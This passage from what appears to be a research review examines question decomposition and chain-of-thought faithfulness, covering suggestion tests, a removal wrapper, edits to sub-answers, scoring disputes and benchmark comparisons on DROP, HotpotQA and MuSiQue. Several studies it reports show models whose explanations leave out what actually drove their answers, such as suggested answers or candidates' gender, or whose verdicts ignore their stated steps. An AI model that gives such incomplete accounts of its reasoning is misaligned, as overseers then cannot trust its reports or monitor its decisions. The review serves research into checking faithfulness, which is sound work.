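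*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) makes a distinction that helps explain why decomposition in one context does so much better than chain of thought on corrupted steps but so much worse here. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects how the model decided, while causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the trace. If a suggestion shapes the sub-answers, and the sub-answers then determine the final answer, the trace drives the answer but omits the reason for it. Such a trace would score high on the corruption test.

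The suggestion test covers only the influence the experimenter added. A second bias, making "A" the right option in all the worked examples, had little effect on the methods with reasoning. Chain of thought lost 1.2 points, decomposition in one context lost 2.8, and factored decomposition gained 2.1, probably by chance. The published summary averages the effects of both biases, giving losses of 11.3 points for chain of thought and 3.6 for factored decomposition. About four fifths of the difference between these two losses comes from the suggested answer.

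The remaining loss of 9.2 points shows that factored decomposition still lets some influence through, either when the model chooses the sub-questions or when it combines the answers. Some traces point to the combining step, because their sub-answers supported more than one option and the model still picked the right one. It must have either guessed or used something missing from the trace.

### A re-implementation on newer models

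In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), Luo, Nahian and colleagues tried factored decomposition on two Qwen3.5 models and one Gemma 4 model. They call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer (a "hidden concept"), and unsound if it cites something that did not influence the answer.

In earlier work, GPT-3.5 was asked to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the male candidate 26 percent of the time. When the experimenters swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the same candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. The model never gave gender as a reason in its explanations.

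Luo and colleagues used 100 questions from BBQ, a dataset designed to elicit social biases. In one, two women are on a conference panel. One woman uses a wheelchair and is taking notes, while the other has blonde hair and is answering questions confidently. The question is who knew the material.

They measured faithfulness in two ways. Causal concept faithfulness compares how far the answers shift when an experimenter changes a piece of information with how often the explanations credit that information. The score is the correlation between the two, so 1 is the best possible result. Simulatability gain measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer to an edited question:

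gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 60 percent of the time without the explanation and 70 percent with it, the gain is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. A misleading explanation makes the gain negative.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal concept faithfulness** | | | |
| ordinary explanation | 0.780 | 0.733 | 0.622 |
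| factored decomposition | 0.825 | 0.781 | 0.717 |
| removal wrapper | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| both | 0.890 | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| **Simulatability gain** | | | |
| ordinary explanation | 0.006 | 0.054 | 0.102 |
| factored decomposition | 0.033 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| removal wrapper | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.134 |
| both | 0.130 | 0.180 | 0.066 |

Factored decomposition raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, but the intervals overlap widely. For Gemma, which gained the most, they run from 0.38 to 0.83 without decomposition and from 0.51 to 0.91 with it. Simply instructing the models to cite exactly the factors that influenced them produced between a seventh and three fifths of that gain. On Gemma, simulatability went down.

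Luo and colleagues compare the number of hidden concepts across all the methods for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. On that model, they counted 12 hidden concepts with ordinary explanations, and factored decomposition did not lower that number.

They attribute this to the first stage, when the model has the full input and a bias can affect which sub-questions it chooses. In the conference example, the decomposer could ask whether someone who answers questions confidently knows the material, and leave out that the other person is preparing a response. The sub-answer would then favour Person 2 even though the word "wheelchair" never appears in its context. Likewise, ModularQA's trace contains the generator's sub-questions but not the reasons for them.

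This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the first stage. The prompt for the last stage instructed the model to accept every sub-answer as correct and use nothing else. However, the prompt also included the complete question again, with the demographic details, and the model may not have followed this instruction. Swapping the details only before the decomposition, or only before the recomposition, would show which stage introduces the bias.

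The results also don't directly contradict those of Radhakrishnan and colleagues. BBQ questions mostly test what to infer from a short description rather than how to link several facts, and the newer models' ordinary explanations already scored fairly well. Luo and colleagues' set of questions with suggested answers would have been the closest comparison, but they did not run factored decomposition on it. They also did not corrupt or truncate any traces.

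### Removing what the explanation does not mention

The removal wrapper, their own method, changes the answer to fit the explanation:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. An auxiliary model lists the pieces of information in the question and identifies those that the explanation does not credit.
3. The auxiliary model deletes the uncredited information.
4. The original model answers the shortened question in a new context, and the wrapper returns this answer with its new explanation.

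In the nursing example, the wrapper would delete the candidates' genders, so they could not influence the second answer. On questions with suggested answers, the wrapper raised the correlation from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma-4-12B. There was much room for improvement because these were questions on which the suggestion had already changed the model's answer. The wrapper also got a perfect score for mentioning the suggestion whenever it mattered, but this follows from the design, since the wrapper deletes every suggestion that the first explanation leaves out.

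The guarantee holds only if the auxiliary model makes no mistakes and the second explanation attributes the answer to the same information as the first. Qwen3.5-9B often failed the second condition. Two of its explanations for the same question differed about a given piece of information 11.4 percent of the time, compared with 7.7 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 6.2 percent for Gemma. The number of hidden concepts fell from 12 to 6 on Qwen3.5-27B and from 19 to 10 on Gemma, but rose from 15 to 16 on Qwen3.5-9B. Adding factored decomposition reduced the number on Qwen3.5-9B to 6, perhaps because it made the answers depend less on which details the wrapper had removed.

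The wrapper does nothing about unsound explanations, so it cannot ensure that the steps in a trace matter to the answer. It also treats pieces of information as independent, although deleting one can change the meaning of another. For complex questions, the first explanation may also omit a fact the model needed, and the wrapper would then delete that fact.

### Editing the sub-answers

The 2023 corruption test could not determine which answers should change. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) solved this by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the final answer, so that each edit to the steps has only one correct final answer.

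The task closest to question decomposition is fact-checking with AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims. The model receives a claim with one to seven yes-or-no sub-questions and an explanation of the evidence for each. It fills in the sub-answers and writes "Supported" or "Refuted". Because the sub-questions are provided, the task tests only the stages after decomposition, and the model produces the sub-answers and the verdict in one context.

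The researchers then edited the list of sub-answers. They changed correct lists so that the verdict should flip, and replaced incorrect lists with correct ones. The model continued from the edited list and wrote only a new verdict.

Somov and colleagues call a model self-consistent if its verdict follows from its own sub-answers, and strongly faithful if its verdict also follows from the edited sub-answers. On the 178 claims, self-consistency averaged about 0.72 and strong faithfulness about 0.49. These averages match the means for eleven of the twelve models in the main table, leaving out the largest. Including it would lower them to 0.70 and 0.46.

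| Model | Verdict fits own sub-answers | Verdict fits edited sub-answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The difference between 0.72 and 0.49 overstates the effect of the edits, because the second figure requires a model to pass two checks instead of one. A model that applied the rule correctly 72 percent of the time, with independent errors before and after the edit, would pass both checks in 0.72² = 52 percent of cases. Comparing the first two columns is more informative. Averaged over the same eleven models, agreement falls from 0.72 with the model's own sub-answers to 0.58 with edited ones. Agreement barely changes for Falcon-3 7B, while the Qwen models in the table usually or often keep a verdict that no longer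 follows from the sub-answers.

These models often don't need the sub-answers. Given the claim and the evidence but no list to fill in, they reached the right verdict 82 percent of the time on average. Editing a sub-answer leaves the evidence in the prompt, so a model that keeps its verdict may be rejecting a sub-answer that the evidence contradicts. That could be sensible for a fact-checker, but it means the sub-answers don't control the verdict.

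Somov and colleagues tested whether it would help to tell the models that someone might have changed the list and that it took priority over everything else. Strong faithfulness rose from 0.26 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1 8B with the most forceful wording, but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen-3 8B. The models' responses to corrections also count against the charitable reading. Across the four tasks, models generally followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that repaired one, although the two rates were closest on AVeriTeC. A user who corrects a wrong sub-answer can't rely on the final answer changing.

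The clearest case of skip-step reasoning comes from a task where models trace the execution of short programs. One program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For the input 3, the trace records the intermediate value 4, and the output is 8. If an experimenter changes the 4 to 7, a model that follows the trace should answer 14, while one that reruns the program from the input will answer 8. Qwen-3 235B's answers were consistent with its own traces in 74 percent of cases, but with edited traces in only 17 percent. As the Qwen models get better at working out the answer directly, they appear to rely less on their traces.

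Scale helps when the final answer does need the intermediate steps. In one task, models use a grading checklist to total a student's score on a chemistry answer. The checklist saves work because the score depends on how many items the student has satisfied. Most of the largest models showed gaps of only 6 to 13 points between self-consistency and strong faithfulness on this task.

Training can make a model more accurate and self-consistent without making it follow the edits. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3 8B to prefer answers that follow an edited list over answers that ignore the edit. On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and self-consistency from 0.72 to 0.93, but strong faithfulness went from 0.31 to 0.29. On the chemistry task, strong faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.73.

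### What changes when a program computes the verdict

Somov and colleagues also had a program, instead of the model, do the last step. The model still filled in the sub-answers, but it passed them as a list of true and false values to the program, which applied the rule. On AVeriTeC, the gap between self-consistency and strong faithfulness fell to 0.03 or less for all eight models in this experiment.

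The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper reports different starting gaps for the same models and task, and doesn't explain the difference. The section on tools gives 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, while the main table gives 0.41 and 0.17. The gap is close to zero with the program in either case.

Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from the difficulty of applying the rule, not from models bypassing the sub-answers. The experiment can't establish this, because it removes both problems together. The model only has to copy the list, so it neither applies the rule nor has a chance to write its own verdict. But for the program-tracing task, the researchers took the same kind of improvement as proof that the models had been bypassing the trace.

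The result does show that models can read an edited list and pass it on accurately. That may be enough for someone building a system, because if a program computes the answer, a user who corrects a sub-answer will get the matching verdict, just as changing a number in ModularQA's last step changes the calculator's result.

Using a program to combine the sub-answers does not show how the model arrived at them. If the model had already settled on the verdict that a claim was false, it could produce sub-answers to fit, and the program would then return that verdict. Editing the sub-answers afterwards would not expose this, because the program would combine the edited ones correctly too. Luo and colleagues make a similar point about systems in which a language model writes a program to compute the answer, since a hidden influence can affect which program it writes. Many complex questions also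 have no fixed rule for combining the sub-answers, so someone would have to write one before a program could combine them.

### Disputes over the scores

Several recent studies question whether tests like these measure faithfulness at all, or show that the result depends on details of the scoring.

Tests that hint at an answer usually require a judgement about whether the trace acknowledges the hint's influence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods of judging to the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4 percent of the traces. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the unclear cases raised this to 82.6 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, found one in 69.7 percent.

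The disagreement was greatest for hints that exploit a model's tendency to please the user. The panel-based method counted 97.3 percent of those traces as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 53.9 percent. Most of the difference comes from traces that mention the hint without treating it as a reason for the answer. The choice of judge can also reverse comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, ranked first of twelve with the panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

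This problem hardly affects the 2023 results, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues found no mention of the suggestion in any of the traces they checked. It matters more for the removal wrapper, because its auxiliary model has to identify which reasons an explanation gives for the answer, and a more lenient model would delete less.

Researchers also disagree about which questions to count. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examined 18 papers and found that some analyses include only correctly answered questions, while others select by different rules or use every case. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and its answer changes as it should after an edit for 30 of those 50 and for 20 of the other 50. Its score is 60 percent on the correctly answered questions but 50 percent overall.

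Pan and Pan express the difference as

difference = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where C is 1 if the original answer is correct, A is 1 if the model responds correctly to the edit, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to occur together. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks, GLM-5.3 responded correctly to 50.7 percent of the edits overall and to 58.1 percent where its original answer had been right, a difference of 7.4 points. For three other models the difference was between 1.6 and 6.0 points, and for two of them it could be due to chance. Part of the reason is that the correctly answered tasks had fewer steps. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace wherever the right response to an edit is known, as it is in the tasks of Somov and colleagues.

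How the steps after an edit are treated also affects the score. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced a step with an irrelevant fact and measured how much less likely the original answer became, both with the later steps rewritten and with them unchanged. They also tried cutting off the trace at that point. The numbers below are drops in the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, so a drop of 1 makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely.

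| Model and task | Later steps rewritten | Later steps kept | Trace cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 1.04 | 2.05 | 2.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.93 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On the word problems, keeping the later steps instead of rewriting them makes Mistral look more dependent on its reasoning and Qwen less so. On StrategyQA, whose questions suit decomposition, all the scores are low.

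Swaroop and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on traces in which the inserted fact had disrupted the reasoning. All three scores rose for every model and task, and accuracy did not change significantly. For Mistral on StrategyQA, the score with rewritten steps rose from 0.07 to 0.72. Higher scores do not necessarily mean greater honesty, because a model that identifies an irrelevant fact and recovers from it scores lower than one whose reasoning is disrupted, and this training rewards disruption.

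A more basic objection is that the tests disagree with human judgement. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought, of which they judged over 300 unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared these labels with a test that removes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. They measured agreement by how often the test gives a randomly chosen faithful trace a better score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, where guessing would give 0.5:

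| Method | All traces | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Language model as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

The step-removal test did worse than guessing. Calling a trace unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong scored 0.696, because 69 percent of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers. This shows how much of a test's apparent success could come from detecting wrong answers, though the method can't be used on new questions, where the right answer isn't known.

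Angdembay and colleagues suggest why the test fails on correct answers. A model that has solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so its answer barely changes, while one that has written a justification for an answer it can't derive may depend more on the exact text. If so, low sensitivity to truncation sometimes indicates competence, and the higher sensitivity that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found for factored decomposition need not mean that its traces are more faithful.

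The labels also have a weakness, because the experts could not observe the models' computations and relied on visible signs in the text, most often a skipped step. A skipped step is evidence about validity at least as much as about faithfulness. The step-removal test measures how strongly the answer depends on the written steps. That dependence is what matters for the narrower question of whether sub-answers drive the final answer, even where the test disagrees with the experts.

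*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) checks the tests without such labels. It edits models to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and counts how often a test scores the faithful one higher.

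## Accuracy and robustness compared with black-box models

A system that can reach an answer only through its sub-answers has fewer ways to get it right, which can lower accuracy, as it did with factored decomposition. How much accuracy ModularQA loses depends heavily on the dataset. Khot and colleagues compared it with two of the best black-box models of 2020, NumNet+V2, designed for DROP's arithmetic, and Quark, designed for HotpotQA. They trained both models first on SQuAD, because ModularQA's span extractor had also been trained on it, and then on the same questions as ModularQA.

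### Scores and scope

| System | Type | DROP selection, F1 | HotpotQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModularQA | sub-questions in words | 87.9 | 61.8 |
| NumNet+V2 | black box for DROP | 91.6 | – |
| Quark | black box for HotpotQA | – | 75.5 |
| BART | black box for text in general | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DecompRC | sub-questions in words, for HotpotQA | – | 70.3 |
| SNMN | module network for HotpotQA | – | 63.1 |

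On DROP, ModularQA is 3.7 points behind NumNet+V2, and nearly all of that gap comes from comparison questions:

| DROP question type | ModularQA | NumNet+V2 | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference | 85.2 | 86.5 | 7.7 |
| comparison | 81.0 | 94.5 | 77.5 |
| complementation | 96.6 | 95.5 | 12.8 |

ModularQA's generator is itself a BART model, so the last column gives a rough idea of what the sub-models add. BART alone almost never subtracts correctly. It does much better on comparisons, probably because the answer is one of two names in the question.

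The DROP scores cover only questions that hand-written rules assign to one of these three types. The rules accept 18.7 percent of the training set and 31 percent of the development set, which supplied the test questions. Because the rules use the correct answer to select difference and complementation questions, the calculator can produce the answer to each of these. ModularQA cannot answer most of the excluded questions, while NumNet+V2 was built for the whole dataset.

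On 5,924 HotpotQA questions that were not selected by type, ModularQA scored 13.7 points below Quark. Much of this gap also reflects ModularQA's limited scope, since about 65 percent of its errors came from sub-questions that need a list or a yes-or-no answer. On 253 questions without such steps, it was only about 2 points behind DecompRC, compared with 8.5 points on all questions.

ModularQA scores higher than module networks on DROP and about the same on HotpotQA. Gupta and colleagues' network for DROP covers a different selection of questions from ModularQA. On the questions that both systems cover, ModularQA scored 92.5 and the network scored 79.1.

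### Training on fewer questions

ModularQA needs complex questions only to train its generator and chain scorer, because the span extractor learns from SQuAD and the calculator doesn't learn at all. It should therefore need fewer of them than a black-box model. Khot and colleagues tested this by training both systems on smaller parts of the DROP selection:

| Training questions | ModularQA, F1 | NumNet+V2, F1 |
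|---|---|---|
| 14,448 (all) | 87.8 | 91.6 |
| 8,782 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| 2,596 | 87.0 | 85.4 |

ModularQA is 1.6 points ahead with the smallest training set, which the paper rounds to 20 percent. That lead is weak evidence by itself. If the two scores come from the 2,371 test questions and their errors are independent, a 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 3.6. ModularQA's score also rose by 1.5 points with 40 percent less training data, so changes of this size can occur for no obvious reason.

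The drops in score with less training data are more convincing. When trained on the smallest set of questions instead of all of them, NumNet+V2 lost 6.2 points and ModularQA lost only 0.8. Part of ModularQA's stability comes from extra computation, since the researchers sampled 15 sub-questions per step instead of 5 when they built training chains from the smallest set. Its hand-written rules also supply knowledge about question types that NumNet+V2 has to learn from examples.

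### How experts make contrast sets

Ordinarily, the same crowdworkers write the training and test sets, so both reflect their habits. In DROP, 2 is the most common answer to "how many" questions. When a question asks which of two events came first, the events usually happened in the order the passage mentions them. A model can learn these patterns and score well without doing the reasoning.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts make small edits to existing test examples, usually changing the right answer. The experts work without looking at a model's output, so that the examples don't target one model's weaknesses. The edits leave most surface patterns intact, so a model that relies on those patterns will tend to get the new example wrong. An adversarial example instead changes the model's answer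 while the right answer stays the same.

The edits to DROP added reasoning steps to questions, reversed or changed the meaning of a phrase (for example "shortest" to "longest", or "how many countries" to "which countries"), or changed the order of events in the question, the passage or the dates. They produced 947 examples in 623 sets. MTMSN, a strong black-box model of the time, fell from 79.9 F1 on the original test questions to 54.2 on the edited ones. It scored lower when the order of events had changed (47.3) than when a question had an additional step (67.5), which suggests that it may have learned to rely on the order of the passage.

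The edited examples could simply be harder than the originals. Gardner and colleagues did not check this on DROP, but on four other datasets, people scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited examples. They also warn that a contrast set can show that a model has not learned the task properly, but not that it has.

### ModularQA on the DROP contrast sets

Khot and colleagues applied their selection rules to the 947 examples and kept 239. On these, ModularQA did better than NumNet+V2:

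| | Ordinary F1 | Contrast F1 | Loss | Ordinary exact match | Contrast exact match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModularQA | 87.9 | 63.3 | 24.6 | 86.6 | 55.7 | 30.9 |
| NumNet+V2 | 91.6 | 56.2 | 35.4 | 90.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 |

ModularQA is more robust in this comparison, but it still loses more than a quarter of its F1.

The paper gives no significance test, and 239 questions is a small sample. The exact-match scores correspond to about 133 and 108 right answers. Treating the two systems' results as independent gives these approximate 95 percent intervals:

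| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| exact match on the contrast sets | 10.5 | 2 to 19 |
| F1 on the contrast sets | 7.1 | −2 to 16 |
| loss of F1 from ordinary to contrast questions | 10.8 | 2 to 20 |

A paired test would be more appropriate, because both systems answered the same questions. Let n be the number of questions that exactly one system answered correctly. ModularQA's net advantage is 25 questions, so the test statistic is

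z = 25 / √n

This exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, if n is below 163. If the systems' errors were unrelated, n would be about 121. It is probably lower, since a question that is hard for one system tends to be hard for the other.

Clustering, by contrast, widens the interval. The full collection has about 1.5 edited examples per set, and examples in the same set share most of their text, so 239 of them provide less information than 239 unrelated questions. In the extreme case where a system always gets a whole set right or wrong, the interval for exact match would widen to about −0.5 to 21.5. ModularQA's advantage on these questions is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

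Even a larger sample of the same kind would not support a general claim that modular systems are more robust. The rules exclude difference questions that contain words such as "shortest", "longest", "first" and "last", although experts often edit questions by changing "shortest" to "longest". A question changed from "how many countries" to "which countries" is likely to need a list, which ModularQA can't produce. The remaining questions therefore mostly suit ModularQA. The published result leaves out the other 708 examples, so it would be the same even if ModularQA had scored zero on all of them. In that case, ModularQA's F1 on the whole collection would be 16.

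The comparison also involves only one black-box model and one dataset. Khot and colleagues don't break the result down by type of edit, although doing so would help explain it. One plausible reason for the result is that the calculator compares two dates correctly whichever event the passage mentions first. NumNet+V2 may instead have learned to rely on the order in which the passage mentions events, as MTMSN seems to have done.

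### Right answers without combining facts

On HotpotQA, the higher scores of black-box models may overstate how well they reason. The dataset's questions mention two facts, but a system can often answer from one. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was established to protect. A system is meant to find out that the reserve protects bonobos and then look up their former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs that come with the question is about an animal, so the system can answer from that paragraph and ignore the reserve.

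To measure how well a model can score using such shortcuts, the researchers trained one that reads each paragraph separately and cannot combine them. It scored 67.1 F1, against 69.6 for DecompRC and 69.8 for the best system they listed. It also scored higher than ModularQA, which got 61.8, although the two models were trained and tested on slightly different data. Decomposition is a disadvantage on a question that needs only one fact, because it adds steps that can go wrong.

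Min and colleagues then examined 100 questions with a bridge entity:

| Type | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| needs both paragraphs | 27 |
| one paragraph is enough because the irrelevant ones are too easy to rule out | 35 |
| one paragraph is enough because the question contains redundant clues | 26 |
| asks for only one fact | 8 |
| wrong or ambiguous answer in the dataset | 4 |

People can use the same shortcuts. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on a sample of bridge questions when they had all ten paragraphs, and 82.1 when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing.

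Replacing the irrelevant paragraphs with more confusing ones only partly solves the problem. The single-paragraph model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after the model was trained on the new kind of paragraph, presumably because the model learned different shortcuts.

These results show that a model can score well without combining facts. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of how much of a model's score could be achieved this way. "DiRe" stands for disconnected reasoning, in which a model handles each fact without using information from the other. Suppose the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model can pick the only sentence that gives a date for a country's independence, and separately pick the sentence about the Cold War, without checking that the years match.

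For a question with two supporting facts, the test works as follows:

1. Remove the first fact from the text and have the model answer the question.
2. Restore the first fact, remove the second, and have the model answer again.
3. Keep whichever answer the model is more confident in.
4. Score that answer, but give it no more credit than the model earned with the full text.

If a model never sees both facts at once, it can't have connected them to reach its answer. Testing under this restriction accounts for all but 17.5 of the 71.9 F1 points that XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored on HotpotQA. A much simpler neural network had about as many points left over, which suggests that XLNet improved on it mostly by getting better at shortcuts that don't require connecting the facts.

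The figure of 17.5 may underestimate XLNet's reasoning, because a model that can guess an answer when a fact is missing might still use that fact when it is there. Decomposing a question also doesn't rule out disconnected reasoning. In ModularQA's trace about *12 Years a Slave*, for example, a model could answer the second sub-question without the first.

### Step-by-step systems on a harder dataset

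The same four researchers then built a dataset in which shortcuts are much rarer. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) explains why this matters. Suppose a model answers each step correctly with probability p, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. Working through all k steps succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, while skipping to the last step succeeds with probability r, however long the question is. With p = 0.8 and four steps, working through every step succeeds at most 41 percent of the time, so any shortcut that succeeds more often is the better strategy. A good dataset therefore needs r to be lower than pᵏ.

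MuSiQue builds complex questions by combining simple ones from existing datasets, instead of asking crowdworkers to invent them. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before accepting a pair, the researchers deleted the linking name from the second question and had trained models try to answer it. They rejected the pair if the models did too well. They also chose irrelevant paragraphs that were hard to rule out, and made sure the training and test sets shared no simple questions or answers. The dataset has 24,814 questions, each with two to four steps.

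The table shows F1 scores for models that can't reason properly because they lack part of the input, along with human scores. For a fair comparison, all the models had about 20,000 training questions.

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| one paragraph at a time | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| question without paragraphs | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| humans | 84.5 | 78.0 |

Systems that rely on shortcuts score about half as high on MuSiQue as on HotpotQA, while people score almost as high, so MuSiQue is better for comparing step-by-step systems with black-box models. Trivedi and colleagues tested two systems of each kind, one that reads all the paragraphs and one that first selects the most relevant ones. The step-by-step systems split the question with a trained decomposer and answer the parts in order. In the last column, each question also appears with a text that lacks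 a necessary fact, and a system gets credit only if it can tell which version is answerable.

| System | Validation F1 | Test F1 | Test F1 with unanswerable versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| black box, all paragraphs | 42.3 | 40.7 | 24.0 |
| step by step, all paragraphs | 45.6 | 46.4 | 32.2 |
| black box, selected paragraphs | 47.3 | 52.3 | 34.8 |
| step by step, selected paragraphs | 49.8 | 49.0 | 32.2 |

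With all paragraphs, the step-by-step system does better throughout. With selected paragraphs, neither system has a clear advantage, since the step-by-step system leads on the validation questions and the black-box model leads on the test questions. On the unanswerable versions, scores fall by 14.2 and 16.8 points for the step-by-step systems and by 16.7 and 17.5 for the black-box models. These versions also test robustness, and decomposition helps much less on them than on the DROP contrast sets.

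Which system scores higher depends on the number of steps in the question. The best step-by-step system scored 57.9 F1 on questions with two steps, 47.9 with three and 28.1 with four. The black-box model that reads all the paragraphs stayed near 42 throughout, about 16 points behind on two-step questions and 14 points ahead on four-step ones. The step-by-step system's decline is consistent with errors carrying over from one step to the next. The black-box model's steady score is harder to explain by reasoning and may be a sign of remaining shortcuts, since their success doesn't depend on the number of steps.

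Better decompositions would help but not solve the problem. When given the correct sub-questions, the best step-by-step system gained 9.4 points but still scored almost 20 points below people.

### A controlled comparison

HotpotQA and MuSiQue use Wikipedia, which is in language models' training data. CommaQA, the synthetic benchmark, avoids this overlap by using invented names, and its sub-models make no errors. Khot and colleagues could therefore use it to isolate the effect of querying sub-models instead of learning the whole task at once.

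The result strongly favours decomposition. A generator trained on correct decompositions reached 100 percent accuracy with search. Black-box models stayed below 50 percent, even though they received the sub-models' knowledge as text and had the relevant facts marked in training.

It is unclear how far this advantage carries over to real questions. The researchers designed the tasks so that the available sub-models could solve them, which HotpotQA doesn't guarantee. The training also differed, since the generator learned from complete decompositions and the black-box models only from relevant facts and answers. Generators trained on decompositions from brute-force search mostly failed, so the advantage depends on both reliable sub-models and good examples of how to use them.

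### Direct answers, chain of thought and decomposition in 2025 and 2026

Current language models can reason before they answer, so black-box models no longer have to do everything in one step. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* compares direct answers with decomposition for nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets. The models had no documents and relied on their memory. In one condition, they received all the sub-questions in a single prompt. In the other, they answered each sub-question in a separate call, without access to the complex question. The table gives unweighted averages over the six datasets for six of the models:

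| Model | Direct accuracy (%) | Change with one prompt | Change with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1 | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2 | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Decomposition raises the score of each open model in the table by more than ten points. It doesn't substantially help the three commercial models, which do slightly worse with separate calls. People had checked every decomposition, so bad sub-questions can't explain the losses. A system that had to write its own sub-questions would probably do even worse.

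GPT-5.1 ran with medium reasoning effort, so it could work through the steps before giving a "direct" answer. The experiment can't distinguish this simpler explanation from the paper's suggestion that the strongest models have internalised the necessary reasoning. The single-prompt condition also included worked examples, which the direct condition lacked, and these may account for some of the smaller models' gains.

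*Omanic*, the benchmark of four-step questions, helps with the first point because Gu and colleagues compared direct answers with chain of thought. They tested both with four answer options and without them:

| Model | Four options, accuracy: direct → chain of thought (%) | No options, exact match: direct → chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 → 70.8 | 22.9 → 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 → 73.1 | 20.7 → 14.8 |
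| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 → 72.6 | 23.5 → 24.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0 → 72.1 | 17.8 → 36.0 |

With answer options, writing out the steps adds 18 to 28 points, so strong models still benefit greatly from intermediate steps, though they don't need to be given the sub-questions. Without options, three of the models gain much less, and Claude's score falls. Wording may explain part of this difference, but reasoning may also help a model rule out wrong options more than it helps it find the answer without options.

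*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) found that Qwen3 models answered separate sub-questions about equally well with and without their thinking mode, but answered the complex questions much better with it. This is another sign that the extra steps help models combine facts they already know.

With all sub-questions in one prompt, each of the six open models gained less over direct answering on HotpotQA than on any other dataset, between −0.7 and 4.6 points. Redundant clues could be the reason. If a question describes a person in two ways, a model that has the whole question can use either description, while a sub-question may contain only the one it doesn't recognise. The paper similarly suggests that when a model answers the complex question correctly but fails on a necessary sub-question, the direct answer probably came from a shortcut.

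### Disagreement as a warning

Even when decomposition doesn't improve a model's answers, it can help identify wrong ones. If a model gives one answer directly and a different one through sub-questions, at least one must be wrong. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* therefore has the model answer only if the two agree and otherwise reply "I don't know".

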